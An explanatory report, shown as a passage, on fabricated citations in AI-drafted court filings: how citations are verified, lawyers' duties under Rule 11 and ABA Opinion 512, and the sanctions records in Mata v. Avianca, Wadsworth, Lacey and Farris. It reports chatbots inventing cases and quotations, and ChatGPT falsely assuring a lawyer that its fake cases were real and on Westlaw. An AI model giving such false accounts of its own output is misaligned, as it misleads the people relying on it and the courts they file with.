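# Fabricated citations in AI-drafted court filings and why lawyers and judges miss them

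## How citations in court filings are meant to be checked

A fabricated citation is a reference in a court filing to a judicial decision or other legal authority that does not exist. Such citations were rare before lawyers and litigants began drafting with generative AI. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with false citations generated by AI models. Some filers were pro se litigants, who appear in court without a lawyer, and others were practicing attorneys, including those in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first drew wide attention to the problem. Anyone with access to a legal database can usually expose an invented case easily by searching for it, and court rules make someone responsible for every filing.

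### What a citation contains

American courts decide disputes partly by precedent. A judge must follow the rulings of higher courts in the same system on the same legal question, and may find rulings from other courts persuasive. A lawyer therefore files a brief, a written argument that cites earlier decisions in which judges ruled the way the lawyer wants this judge to rule. The judge can look up those decisions and check whether they support the argument. In the view of Liu and colleagues, a brief that cites nonexistent decisions is pointing to made-up law.

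Suppose a brief contains this sentence: Relying on fake opinions is "an abuse of the adversary system." *Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610, 615 (2d Cir. 2024). The case is real. In it, a federal appeals court referred a lawyer to its grievance panel for citing a nonexistent decision. The citation follows the Bluebook, the standard American citation manual, and comes apart like this:

| Part | In this example | Meaning |
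|---|---|---|
| Case name | Park v. Kim | The parties |
| Volume | 91 | The volume in which the decision appears |
| Reporter | F.4th | *Federal Reporter*, fourth series, which publishes federal appeals decisions |
| First page | 610 | Where the decision begins |
| Pincite | 615 | The exact page with the quoted words |
| Court | 2d Cir. | The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont |
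| Year | 2024 | The date of decision |

The parts of a citation overlap, which makes errors easier to catch. Volume 91, page 610 can belong to only one set of parties, one court and one year, so anyone who opens the volume can see that a name or date is wrong. For the many decisions that never appear in a printed reporter, lawyers cite a database number such as 2019 WL 1396975, where WL stands for Westlaw, a subscription research service. Filers treat the pincite as optional more often than any other part, but courts care about it. In 2024 a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer who had omitted pincites that it would disregard case citations without them.

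### The existence check and the support check

Checking a citation requires both an existence check and a support check. The existence check confirms that the case is real and that the citation matches its name. The support check takes much more work because it requires reading the decision to confirm that it backs the claim in the brief.

The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* recommend checking that a case exists by searching a case law database for the case name alone, then for the citation without the parties' names, and comparing the details of the results. Typing "91 F.4th 610" into Westlaw or its main competitor, Lexis, opens *Park v. Kim*. CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, works much the same way. A lawyer can also look up the case in a library that has the printed volumes. When the case is there, the check should take less than a minute.

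Software can speed up the checking. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, a user can submit about 50 pages of text at once, and CourtListener will pick out the case citations and compare up to 60 a minute with a database of 18.1 million. It returns one code for a properly formed citation that it cannot find and another for a citation to a reporter that does not exist (the documentation's example is "33 Umbrella 422"). Since May 2026, users have also been able to run these searches inside Anthropic's chatbot (O'Diah 2026, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*).

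A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. When Liu and colleagues ran 27,949 citations from federal appellate briefs through CourtListener, 2,854 of them, about one in ten, had no match. The briefs dated from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers were drafting with chatbots, and most of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes the same gap in a checking tool built on CourtListener, which gave the same warning for real cases that had only a Westlaw number as for cases the reviewer had made up.

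Someone who gets no match therefore has to keep looking, which can take ten minutes or more. In an order included in legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, a federal court in Kansas described its search for a supposed local decision involving Allstate Insurance. The Westlaw number did not lead to the decision. The court's electronic filing system had no case between those parties. The docket number had too few digits for that district, and no judge there had the initials attached to it.

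To check that *Park v. Kim* supports the point it is cited for, the reader finds the quoted words on page 615 and reads enough around them to be sure that the court is giving its own view and not summarizing a party's argument. Here the words are on the page, but the Second Circuit was quoting *Mata*, which a careful brief would note in parentheses. The reader also runs the case through a citator, a service that lists later decisions and shows whether a court has overruled the case. Westlaw and Lexis both sell citators, but CourtListener does not show whether a precedent is still good law.

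Checking one quotation this way probably takes about five minutes. Confirming what a case as a whole decided takes longer, since an opinion of 5,000 words takes 20 minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. These are estimates from the steps involved, not timings of lawyers at work. The briefs in the Princeton collection averaged about 87 citations each, though a few dozen very long briefs raise that average. For 87 citations, existence checks at one minute each take about an hour and a half, support checks at five minutes each take more than seven hours, and reading every opinion in full at 20 minutes each takes 29 hours. For a short motion with 15 citations, the existence checks take 15 minutes and the five-minute support checks take an hour and a quarter. A lawyer short of time on the night of a deadline can almost always fit in the existence checks, but the support checks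 take about five times as long.

### Who is supposed to check

The first person meant to check the citations is the drafter, who may be a junior lawyer, a paralegal, an outside contractor or the person who will sign the filing. A drafter who is a lawyer owes the client competent work under the ethics rules. A paralegal has no law license, so the responsibility falls on the supervising lawyers.

The lawyer who signs a filing has an explicit duty to check it under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs civil filings in federal trial courts. Richmond (2025) sets out the rule's text in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*. At least one attorney of record must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, or the party must sign if there is no lawyer. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, to the best of their knowledge "formed after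 an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances," that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. The certification also covers the factual claims and the purpose of the filing.

That language doesn't mention citations, but it implies a duty to check them, since a case that does not exist cannot be existing law. In *Park v. Kim*, the Second Circuit concluded that a lawyer must at least read the authorities in the brief to confirm that they exist. A judge in the Southern District of New York reminds filers in a notice that they certify having "verified all cited sources for accuracy." The signer cannot hand this duty to a colleague, because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that a signature is a statement that the signer has personally applied his or her judgment.

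The committee that drafted the 1983 version of the rule listed the time available to the signer among the circumstances that determine what is "reasonable under the circumstances." A lack of time might excuse a lawyer who had only a day to investigate complicated facts, but it is hard to see how it would excuse skipping a search that takes a minute.

Enforcement is also less strict than the duty. A judge who finds a violation may, but need not, impose a sanction such as a fine or an order to pay the other side's fees, and the sanction must go no further than deterrence requires. When an opponent asks for sanctions, courts apply an objective standard of reasonableness. Courts disagree about which standard applies when the judge raises the matter without a request, usually through an order to show cause, which directs the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. Richmond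 reports that the First and Fifth Circuits keep the objective standard, while the Second Circuit requires subjective bad faith. So when the judge raises the matter, a lawyer who honestly but carelessly trusted a chatbot is less likely to be sanctioned in New York (Second Circuit) than in Boston (First Circuit). Rodriguez (2026) reviewed Rule 11 decisions on AI-invented authorities and found that judges have applied the rule inconsistently.

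Professional ethics rules also bind lawyers in every court. The American Bar Association's ethics committee applied them to AI in Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, in July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must independently verify AI output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts, for instance, may not need to reread every contract that it summarizes. The committee was stricter about court papers. Before filing, lawyers must review AI output, including its citations, and correct misstatements of law, omissions of controlling authority and misleading arguments. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and supervisors must make sure that lawyers and staff receive training and follow those policies. The opinion is advisory, and each state adopts and enforces its own ethics rules, most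 of them modeled on the ABA's.

Co-counsel are meant to provide a third check on citations. Lawyers from out of state often work with a local lawyer who signs the filings and may do little else. Under Rule 11, that signature carries the same certification as any other. In practice, a judge may be more lenient with someone who signed as a courtesy, and Richmond thinks there is a good argument against sanctioning such a lawyer who had no reason to suspect a problem. A colleague who neither signs nor otherwise presents the paper certifies nothing, but a court can still sanction an attorney or firm that is "responsible for the violation."

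Rule 11 does not require opposing counsel to check the other side's citations, but they have a strong reason to, because they owe their own client competent representation and finding an invented case would help that client. A lawyer who finds one can serve a motion for sanctions on the other side, which then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing before the motion goes to the judge.

If opposing counsel miss the error, it reaches the judge's chambers. There a law clerk, a lawyer on the judge's staff who researches and drafts opinions, reviews the filings and verifies their arguments. The judge reviews them last. The federal judiciary's code of conduct calls on judges to be faithful to the law and maintain professional competence in it, but no general rule obliges them to look up every case the parties cite. Liu and colleagues list several courts that have described opposing counsel,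 clerks and judges as badly placed to check citations. Only the people who present a filing to the court certify anything about its contents, and everyone who reads it afterward has some excuse for assuming that they checked it.

### How a language model cites a case that does not exist

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Its training data include many legal citations in the same rigid format, so it learns that format very well. It will supply two believable surnames, a reporter that fits the court and a volume number that fits the year, but prediction alone involves no check that the combination belongs to a real decision. Products that use retrieval-augmented generation search a document database first, but they still write their answers by prediction.

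Fabricated citations can be close to right. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a ChatGPT model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)." The format is correct, but that page of volume 995 belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A federal court in the District of Arizona, drawing on an earlier California decision, said that invented cases usually have realistic names and cite actual courts and dates. A tired reader who checks only whether a citation looks correct will not catch an error like this.

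### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in real filings into five types. In a post on the same research, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain that a database lookup can identify nonexistent cases and mismatched names, while finding the other errors requires access to the opinion itself. For a person with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription, the errors rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest to check.

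A nonexistent case is the simplest kind of fabricated citation. One brief to the Sixth Circuit cited "Berg v. Knox Cnty., TN, 2024 WL 2012345." LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the Westlaw number produced no result and that the only document on Westlaw citing such a Sixth Circuit decision was the party's own briefing.

When a citation pairs a case name with another case's number, searching the number finds a case, but the wrong one. A plaintiff's attorney in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as 2019 WL 1396975, a number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York. A checker who confirms only that the number leads to a case will miss the error.

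Checking a quotation requires the text of the opinion, but searching it for the quoted words is usually enough. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct." Those words do not appear in the decision.

To catch a wrong pincite (the specific page cited), the checker needs a copy with the official page numbers and has to find the page where the passage appears. People made this mistake long before AI. A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga*, for example, cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for material on page 68. This check is harder for software than for people because free databases often lack the page numbers. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from briefs and had AI systems look for them. A system running GPT-5, a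 2025 model, found all the nonexistent cases and mismatched names and 95.2% of the misquotations, but only 52.8% of the wrong pincites.

Misrepresented content is the hardest error for a person to check. The case is real and correctly cited, but it does not support the claim. A defense lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The decision contains nothing about identifying a speaker's defamatory words. A search will not reveal this, so someone has to read the opinion and judge what it stands for, and lawyers can disagree. The GPT-5 system found 83.2% of these errors. Liu and colleagues call this type the hardest to detect across all systems, although five of the six they tested did worse on pincites. When a senior expert on their team reviewed 40 of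 the planted misrepresentations, the team agreed on 95% of them, and the rest were borderline.

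## How lawyers missed fabricated citations in the sanctioned cases

Most of what is known about how lawyers miss invented citations comes from sanctions proceedings, in which a judge asks what happened and the lawyers answer in writing, usually under oath. *Mata v. Avianca* produced one of the fullest records. Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, made 51 findings of fact after questioning the two lawyers at a hearing. The findings are detailed enough to trace events by date and identify where checking whether the cited cases existed would have ended the matter.

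### *Mata v. Avianca*, January to June 2023

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. On January 13, 2023, Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers injuries on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. He had litigated for about 30 years, but only in state court. His firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its subscription to a smaller service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He asked for an extra month to respond, citing a planned vacation, and the court agreed.

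Schwartz then tried ChatGPT, which he had heard about from relatives and the press and took to be a kind of "super search engine." He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it replied with general statements and the conclusion he wanted, but no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, then for "specific holdings," then for "more cases," and ChatGPT made up cases in response. In every research prompt that Castel quotes, Schwartz asked for support for his argument, not whether courts had rejected it.

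Checking whether the cases existed could have stopped the matter here, and Schwartz did look for the main one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He knew of free websites that display a decision when the user enters its citation, but he could not find the case. His testimony leaves open whether he searched before filing the brief or in April, when the judge demanded copies. He also confirmed two of ChatGPT's other cases on Fastcase. He told the judge he had reasoned that *Varghese* might be unpublished, on appeal, or hard to get. Such explanations are sometimes right for a decision that has only a database number, but ChatGPT had given *Varghese* a citation to a printed reporter, 925 F.3d 1339. That page falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court.

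Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury on March 1. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. As far as Judge Castel could find, he also asked Schwartz nothing about the research. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed the work was reliable. Searching a database for any of the invented citations would have exposed the problem before the court saw the filing.

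On March 15, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not locate most of the cases, and listed seven by name and citation. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but did not tell LoDuca what was in it. Neither withdrew their filing. By then, looking up the cases required no suspicion or initiative, because the reply listed which ones to check.

On April 11 and 12, after his own search had also failed, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. Schwartz understood from the orders that the court had looked for the cases and not found them. LoDuca asked for another week, falsely claiming that he was on vacation. Schwartz was the one who was away, and Castel later treated the lie as evidence of bad faith.

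On April 25, Schwartz drafted an affidavit for LoDuca's signature and attached what purported to be eight of the nine decisions, some of them only excerpts. The affidavit conceded that the ninth could not be found, although it too had a Federal Reporter citation. LoDuca looked the document over and signed it. Reading the first pages of the *Varghese* text would have been enough to spot the problem. It opens as a claim over the death of George Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish." One of the three judges supposedly on the panel sits on a different court of appeals. In his May 4 order to show cause (available on Justia), Castel also pointed out that the notary had dated the affidavit January 25, before the filing it defended existed.

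Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that the cases were real and available on Westlaw and Lexis. This could not verify that the cases existed, because the answer came from the same process that had produced the citations. Schwartz gave two accounts of when and why he asked. In a May 25 affidavit, he implied that the answers had reassured him before a filing. In a June 6 declaration, he said the exchange took place after the May 4 order, when he already suspected the truth.

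The May 25 affidavit was also the first admission that ChatGPT had invented the cases, 71 days after Avianca's warning. On June 22, Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as an author of a fake opinion. He based his finding of bad faith on LoDuca's signing without any inquiry, Schwartz's avoiding a fact he had good reason to suspect, and what both men later told the court. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

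Even the lawyers whom Schwartz and the firm hired for the sanctions proceeding listed three of the fake cases in their brief's table of authorities, as though they were real. They caught the mistake themselves and corrected it in a later version.

### Nobody looked up the source

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming family sued over a fire that they blamed on a hoverboard. In January 2025, a year and a half after lawyers began hearing about *Mata*, the family's lawyers filed motions in limine, which ask a judge to keep certain evidence from the jury. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist.

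The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) traces the error to one drafter at Morgan & Morgan, a large national firm. He wrote the motions and uploaded them to the firm's in-house AI platform to add legal authority, with prompts such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine." He pasted in the results without checking them. Unlike Schwartz, he seems to have had access to a proper legal database, since his other filings in the case cited real decisions by their Westlaw numbers. Checking whether the nine cases existed would have taken him about nine minutes, assuming a minute for each.

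Three lawyers' electronic signatures appeared on the motions, but two of the three had not seen them. One was the drafter's supervisor, who had suggested a topic for the motions, and the other was local counsel, who had sponsored the out-of-state lawyers' admission to the court. The judge thought that even a quick look might have made them suspicious. The citations to the invented cases had no pincites, and those with database numbers gave only a year where the standard format calls for a full date. The judge fined the supervisor and local counsel $1,000 each for failing to make any inquiry. He fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case.

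In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, Morgan (2025), the supervisor, explained under oath why he did not ask to see the motions. He described a colleague with 15 years of experience, a top peer rating and no earlier problems at the firm, who had been running the case for nearly a year. It was normal for a motion to go out without Morgan's review. He said he would have required a full check if he had known that AI was involved, but the drafter had not told him. That makes the check depend on knowing how a colleague did the research, a condition that Rule 11 does not contain.

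### Each lawyer assumed that another had checked

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in Los Angeles, the false citations got past at least four lawyers at two firms, whereas only one lawyer handled the text in *Wadsworth*. The sanctions file from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) includes sworn statements from three of the *Lacey* lawyers, so readers can compare their assumptions.

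On April 7, 2025, Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle part of the case, asked both sides for short briefs on whether State Farm could withhold certain documents. The senior lawyer on Lacey's side, a partner at Ellis George, had no time to write his side's brief because he was preparing for a trial that would begin on April 14, the day the brief was due. He researched the question with three AI tools (Google's Gemini and two from Westlaw's owner) and emailed an outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, a large international firm, without mentioning that he had used AI.

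An associate at K&L Gates turned the outline into a brief. He checked the cases he found in his own Westlaw research but did not check the ones in the outline, because he had once worked at Ellis George, respected its standards and believed that someone there had already checked them. A K&L Gates partner read the draft over the weekend and gave general comments without going through the citations. When Ellis George offered to finalize and file the brief, he "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that this would include a cite check. The Ellis George partner assumed that someone had checked the brief thoroughly before filing.

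The associate's account is the most informative of the three. He knew how to verify a case, and he checked the citations he had found himself for the same brief that same week. He did not check the ones in the outline because they came from a respected senior lawyer. In the outline, the chatbot's output looked like a colleague's work, and nobody who handled it afterward could tell the difference.

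About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations were false. Wilner found the first problems within about four hours of receiving the brief, when he went to Westlaw to read more about the authorities because they had "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" him. A long quotation that strongly supported Lacey's side was not in the decision cited. He then searched for *Booth v. Allstate* by citation and by name, and found nothing. He later wrote that he had come close to putting the material in a judicial order. The invented authorities drew his attention because they were so helpful, and he might not have looked up less persuasive ones.

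Wilner struck the briefs, denied the discovery Lacey sought and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He did not sanction the individual lawyers, calling the episode a "collective debacle."

Local counsel are especially exposed to this kind of failure because their work often starts after someone else has finished the draft. In November 2026, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the third, the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The Wyoming local counsel, who never received the motions, had paid $1,000. Judges evidently disagree about how far receiving a draft late,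 or not at all, excuses local counsel.

The English High Court's June 2025 ruling in *Ayinde* also covered a second case, *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank*, in which a solicitor had relied on legal research done by his own client. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The court was clearly troubled that a lawyer would depend on a layman for the law, rather than the other way around.

A second lawyer can also catch fabricated citations. Wilner's order cites *United States v. Cohen*, a 2024 New York case in which a defense lawyer volunteered to the court that she had been unable to verify citations in a colleague's brief. The lawyers in *Lacey* had each left that checking to someone else. The judge in *Cohen* declined to find bad faith.

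### Trust in a product sold to lawyers

Schwartz used a general chatbot with no connection to a legal database. Since then, the large legal publishers have built AI into their research services, which a lawyer might reasonably expect to be more reliable. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, a lawyer used one of these services, Westlaw's CoCounsel, to write two appeal briefs for a client challenging his prison sentence.

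The court-appointed lawyer, who was to be paid with public funds, had practiced for 40 years without discipline. A staff member uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the main brief. The lawyer then worked in the same file for six hours. He used the same process for the reply brief. The main brief still had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results" when it reached the court, which first made the judges suspicious.

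Every authority in question was real, so checking whether they existed would not have revealed the errors. Three quotations in the brief did not appear in the cited sources, and the judges could find no similar wording elsewhere. The brief also said that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a longer sentence for a leadership role in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone. The defendant in *Anthony* had conceded that he did, and the court ruled for him on a separate question about how to count participants.

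The lawyer would have found the most damaging error if he had opened *Washington* and read its outcome, and he could probably have searched the cited sources for the three quotations in fifteen minutes. He had six hours and apparently a Westlaw subscription, but he spent the time supplementing the draft. Editing could feel like checking because both involve close reading, but a writer can improve every sentence of a brief without opening any of the cases it cites.

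The court removed the lawyer from the appeal, denied him payment for it and referred him for possible discipline. It held that lawyers have a duty to verify whatever tool they use, and cited several decisions, including the Fifth Circuit's ruling that year in *Fletcher v. Experian*. It also warned that the duty applies even when the tool comes from a trusted legal publisher.

*Lacey* may belong here too, but nobody established which of the three tools produced the false material. The Ellis George partner said he could not tell whether one of them had returned it or he had made mistakes in copying his research. Copying mistakes are a poor explanation for *Booth*, which came with a name, a reporter citation, a year and a quotation, though they might explain a wrong page number.

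### When the other side misses it too

In two of these cases, opposing counsel looked up the citations quickly. Avianca's lawyers took 14 days and Walmart's side took seven. In *Lacey* the defense had no chance to do so because both sides filed at the same time. In *Farris* the Sixth Circuit said it found the errors in its own review and mentioned no warning from the prosecution.

Opposing counsel offered no such protection in a Mississippi case from June 2026. Amir (2026), in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*, reported that a judge had taken lawyers off the case after finding that both sides were using AI to argue it. A lawyer who has not opened the cases in his own brief is unlikely to open the ones in his opponent's and has less reason to raise the subject, which leaves only the judge's chambers to check the citations.

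### Corrections that failed

After being warned that something was wrong, lawyers took anywhere from days to months to acknowledge the cause, even though they often knew exactly which citation to look up.

| Case | Filing | First warning | Who gave it | Lawyers admit AI was the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | March 1, 2023 | March 15 | Opposing counsel | May 25 (71 days after the warning) |
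| *Wadsworth* | January 22, 2025 | January 29 | Opposing counsel | February 10 (12 days) |
| *Lacey* | April 14, 2025 | April 14 | Special master | April 18 (4 days) |

In *Wadsworth*, the defendants raised the possible use of AI in their response on January 29, but the plaintiffs' lawyers apparently did not realize their mistake until the judge's order to show cause on February 6. The judge said they could have acted sooner but acknowledged that lawyers are busy. In both *Mata* and *Wadsworth*, the lawyers admitted the problem only after a judge's order, although their opponents had already raised it. Lawyers are used to opponents calling their citations wrong and may discount such accusations.

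The *Lacey* lawyers responded to Wilner's email within two hours, which was part of the problem. They replaced the two citations he had asked about and resubmitted the brief, with a note saying that the originals had been "inadvertently included." The brief still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. The K&L Gates partner later said he had been confident that the problem was limited to the two citations Wilner had caught, and had attributed it to technical difficulties with the filing system. Wilner considered this resubmission perhaps the worst part of the episode. An invented case, unlike a wrong page number, makes the research behind the whole document suspect.

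The replacements also had problems. The brief had cited *Booth* for a sentence about how California courts treat insurers, but the substitute was an Arizona Supreme Court decision. The new quotation for the other citation was real, but Wilner found it on page 483, and the brief still cited page 489.

Wilner then ordered a full review of every citation. Three lawyers each swore that they had done one and submitted a list of corrections. The lists are nearly identical and share new mistakes. All three move that quotation to page 477. They also replace *Booth* with a real Ohio decision, *Boone v. Vanliner*, but cite volume 9 of the Ohio reports instead of volume 91, and they place a 1988 New York decision in the *Atlantic Reporter*, which does not cover New York. These errors are minor compared with an invented case, and they look like ordinary human slips that passed from one declaration to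 the next. But they survived three reviews by lawyers who were writing under oath, solely about the accuracy of citations, to a judge who was considering sanctions.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but kept the false statements of law. Without the quotation marks, a filing misrepresents an authority instead of misquoting it, which is much harder to catch. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, ruled on sanctions in the case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, on November 13, 2026.

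A prominent firm was involved in what appears to be the same matter. According to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney*, the judge faulted the lawyer for failing to verify the brief, ordered him to pay $2,500 and chose not to penalize the firm. Large firms usually have more people and better databases than Schwartz had, and some have strict rules on AI. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from tools such as CoCounsel until they had completed the firm's training, and neither of its lawyers who gave statements in *Lacey* had access. The rule controlled which tools the firm's lawyers could use, but the false citations arrived by email from another firm.

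Other lawyers responded to a warning with denial or delay. In *United States v. Hayes*, a California criminal case from January 2025, a defense lawyer called the fabricated citations an "inadvertent citation error," and the judge found his account of their source inaccurate and misleading. In *Ayinde*, the other English case, a barrister cited five nonexistent decisions in a housing claim against a London council. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the solicitors on her side dismissed the errors as cosmetic. The barrister denied using AI to draft the document, but the High Court did not believe her and concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI.

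*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, lasted longer than any of these. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) counts 15 invented cases and eight false quotations in three briefs over five months. The lawyers therefore had at least two later chances to find the errors in what they had already filed. The court sanctioned both the lawyers and their client, and acknowledged that the conduct and the penalties were extreme.

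Nobody learns how fabricated citations got into a filing when the lawyers contest the court's inquiry instead of answering it, as two Tennessee lawyers did in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. Brown (2026), in *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, reports that they had cited fake cases and misrepresented a lower court's sanctions order. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), the Sixth Circuit had to consider whether its own order to show cause was void, whether the order had come from improper one-sided communications, and how attorney-client privilege applied.

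### The reasons lawyers gave

Lack of time comes up in several accounts. The Ellis George partner sent an outline because he was about to start a trial, and he blamed "haste" for the missing cite check. The Delaware local counsel received his brief at the last minute. The judge in *Wadsworth* offered heavy caseloads as a partial excuse for the week the lawyers lost after the warning.

These claims are believable, but the lawyers appear to have had enough time to check their citations. At the rough speeds estimated earlier, confirming that the 27 citations in *Lacey* existed would have taken about half an hour, and checking whether they supported the brief's claims, at five minutes each, a little over two hours. The team had a week. Schwartz had 47 days between Avianca's motion and his own filing, including the extra month he had asked for. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours editing. Time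 pressure more plausibly led the lawyers to put drafting ahead of checking, because they needed a finished brief to file and a finished brief doesn't show whether its citations were checked.

Inexperience with the tool is almost as common. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT. The *Wadsworth* drafter said he had never used AI in that way, and the *Farris* lawyer said it was his first time using CoCounsel "in this way for a Court of Appeals brief." It is odd that all three were caught on what they described as a first attempt. Beginners may make more mistakes, or invented citations may be so common that first attempts often contain them. Lawyers may also describe their earlier use narrowly. The *Wadsworth* and *Farris* statements are both consistent with a good deal of other AI use.

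Some lawyers had been told about the risk but did not connect it with the document they were working on. The Ellis George partner had recently attended a firm training on CoCounsel and had read the California bar's guidance on AI, which he understood to mean that he had to double-check sources. Morgan & Morgan had trained its lawyers, including the *Wadsworth* drafter, when it introduced its platform two months before the filing.

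LoDuca, Morgan and both K&L Gates lawyers also said, in similar terms, that they had trusted other people because of a long relationship, a fine reputation and no earlier trouble. Of all the reasons, this one fits the surrounding facts best. It explains why the associate checked only half of a brief and why lawyers signed without reading anything.

### Why these explanations are weak evidence

A lawyer answering an order to show cause is trying to avoid or reduce a penalty. In the Second Circuit, where Judge Castel had to find subjective bad faith, a sincere belief that the cases were real is close to a complete defense. In Wyoming the standard is objective, but the judge still reduced the drafter's fine for honesty and candor. Under either standard, a lawyer's best account is an innocent mistake followed by prompt remorse, so some lawyers will give that account even when it isn't true.

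In *Mata*, Schwartz's account changed under questioning. He swore that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then admitted at the hearing that he had done no other research. He testified that he thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department," but soon agreed that it meant the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. Judge Castel did not believe the first answer about "F.3d." He also rejected Schwartz's claim that he still could not imagine the cases were fake in late April, after opposing counsel and the court had both failed to find them.

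Few other lawyers have faced that kind of examination. Wilner held a hearing in *Lacey*, but he accepted the sworn accounts, writing that he had no reason to doubt them. The accounts may well be true, but they are not independent. Both K&L Gates lawyers attributed the errors to an "honest miscommunication," and all three declarations reproduce the same list with the same mistakes. In his declaration, Morgan relays the drafter's explanation secondhand. He also argues that nobody could reasonably have foreseen an unverified filing from so experienced a lawyer, while noting that the firm's message after the incident cautioned its lawyers about hallucinations "again."

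The cases are also a skewed sample, because they leave out lawyers who were just as rushed and trusting but looked up the citations and deleted the fakes. Most litigators are busy, so without those lawyers for comparison, the fact that many sanctioned lawyers were busy is weak evidence that being busy caused the failure.

Schwartz's prompts, the file name in *Farris*, the successive versions of the *Lacey* brief and the dates on all of them deserve more confidence than other parts of the record because they existed before anyone had to justify their conduct. Admissions that hurt the speaker are also more credible than excuses. Schwartz told Castel that he had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, and that answer became a main ground for the finding of bad faith against him.

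## How fabricated citations reached judges' own orders

In *Lacey*, the special master caught the invented authorities before they reached his order. Other judges have issued orders that contained fabricated citations. The consequences are more serious in an order than in a brief, because an order binds the parties and lawyers in later cases may cite it as authority.

Invented material has usually reached orders either because a lawyer for one side drafted the order with AI and the judge signed it, or because someone on the judge's staff used AI to research or write the ruling.

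### Orders drafted by one side's lawyer

Many American trial judges, especially in state courts, have crowded dockets and little help from law clerks, so they ask lawyers for proposed orders, which are rulings that one side's lawyer writes for the judge to edit and sign. The winning side often writes the order after the judge has announced a decision, but lawyers also submit proposed orders with their motions. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticized judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but it did not forbid the practice. It held that copied findings of fact are still the judge's own, and that appeals courts must defer to them as they would to any others.

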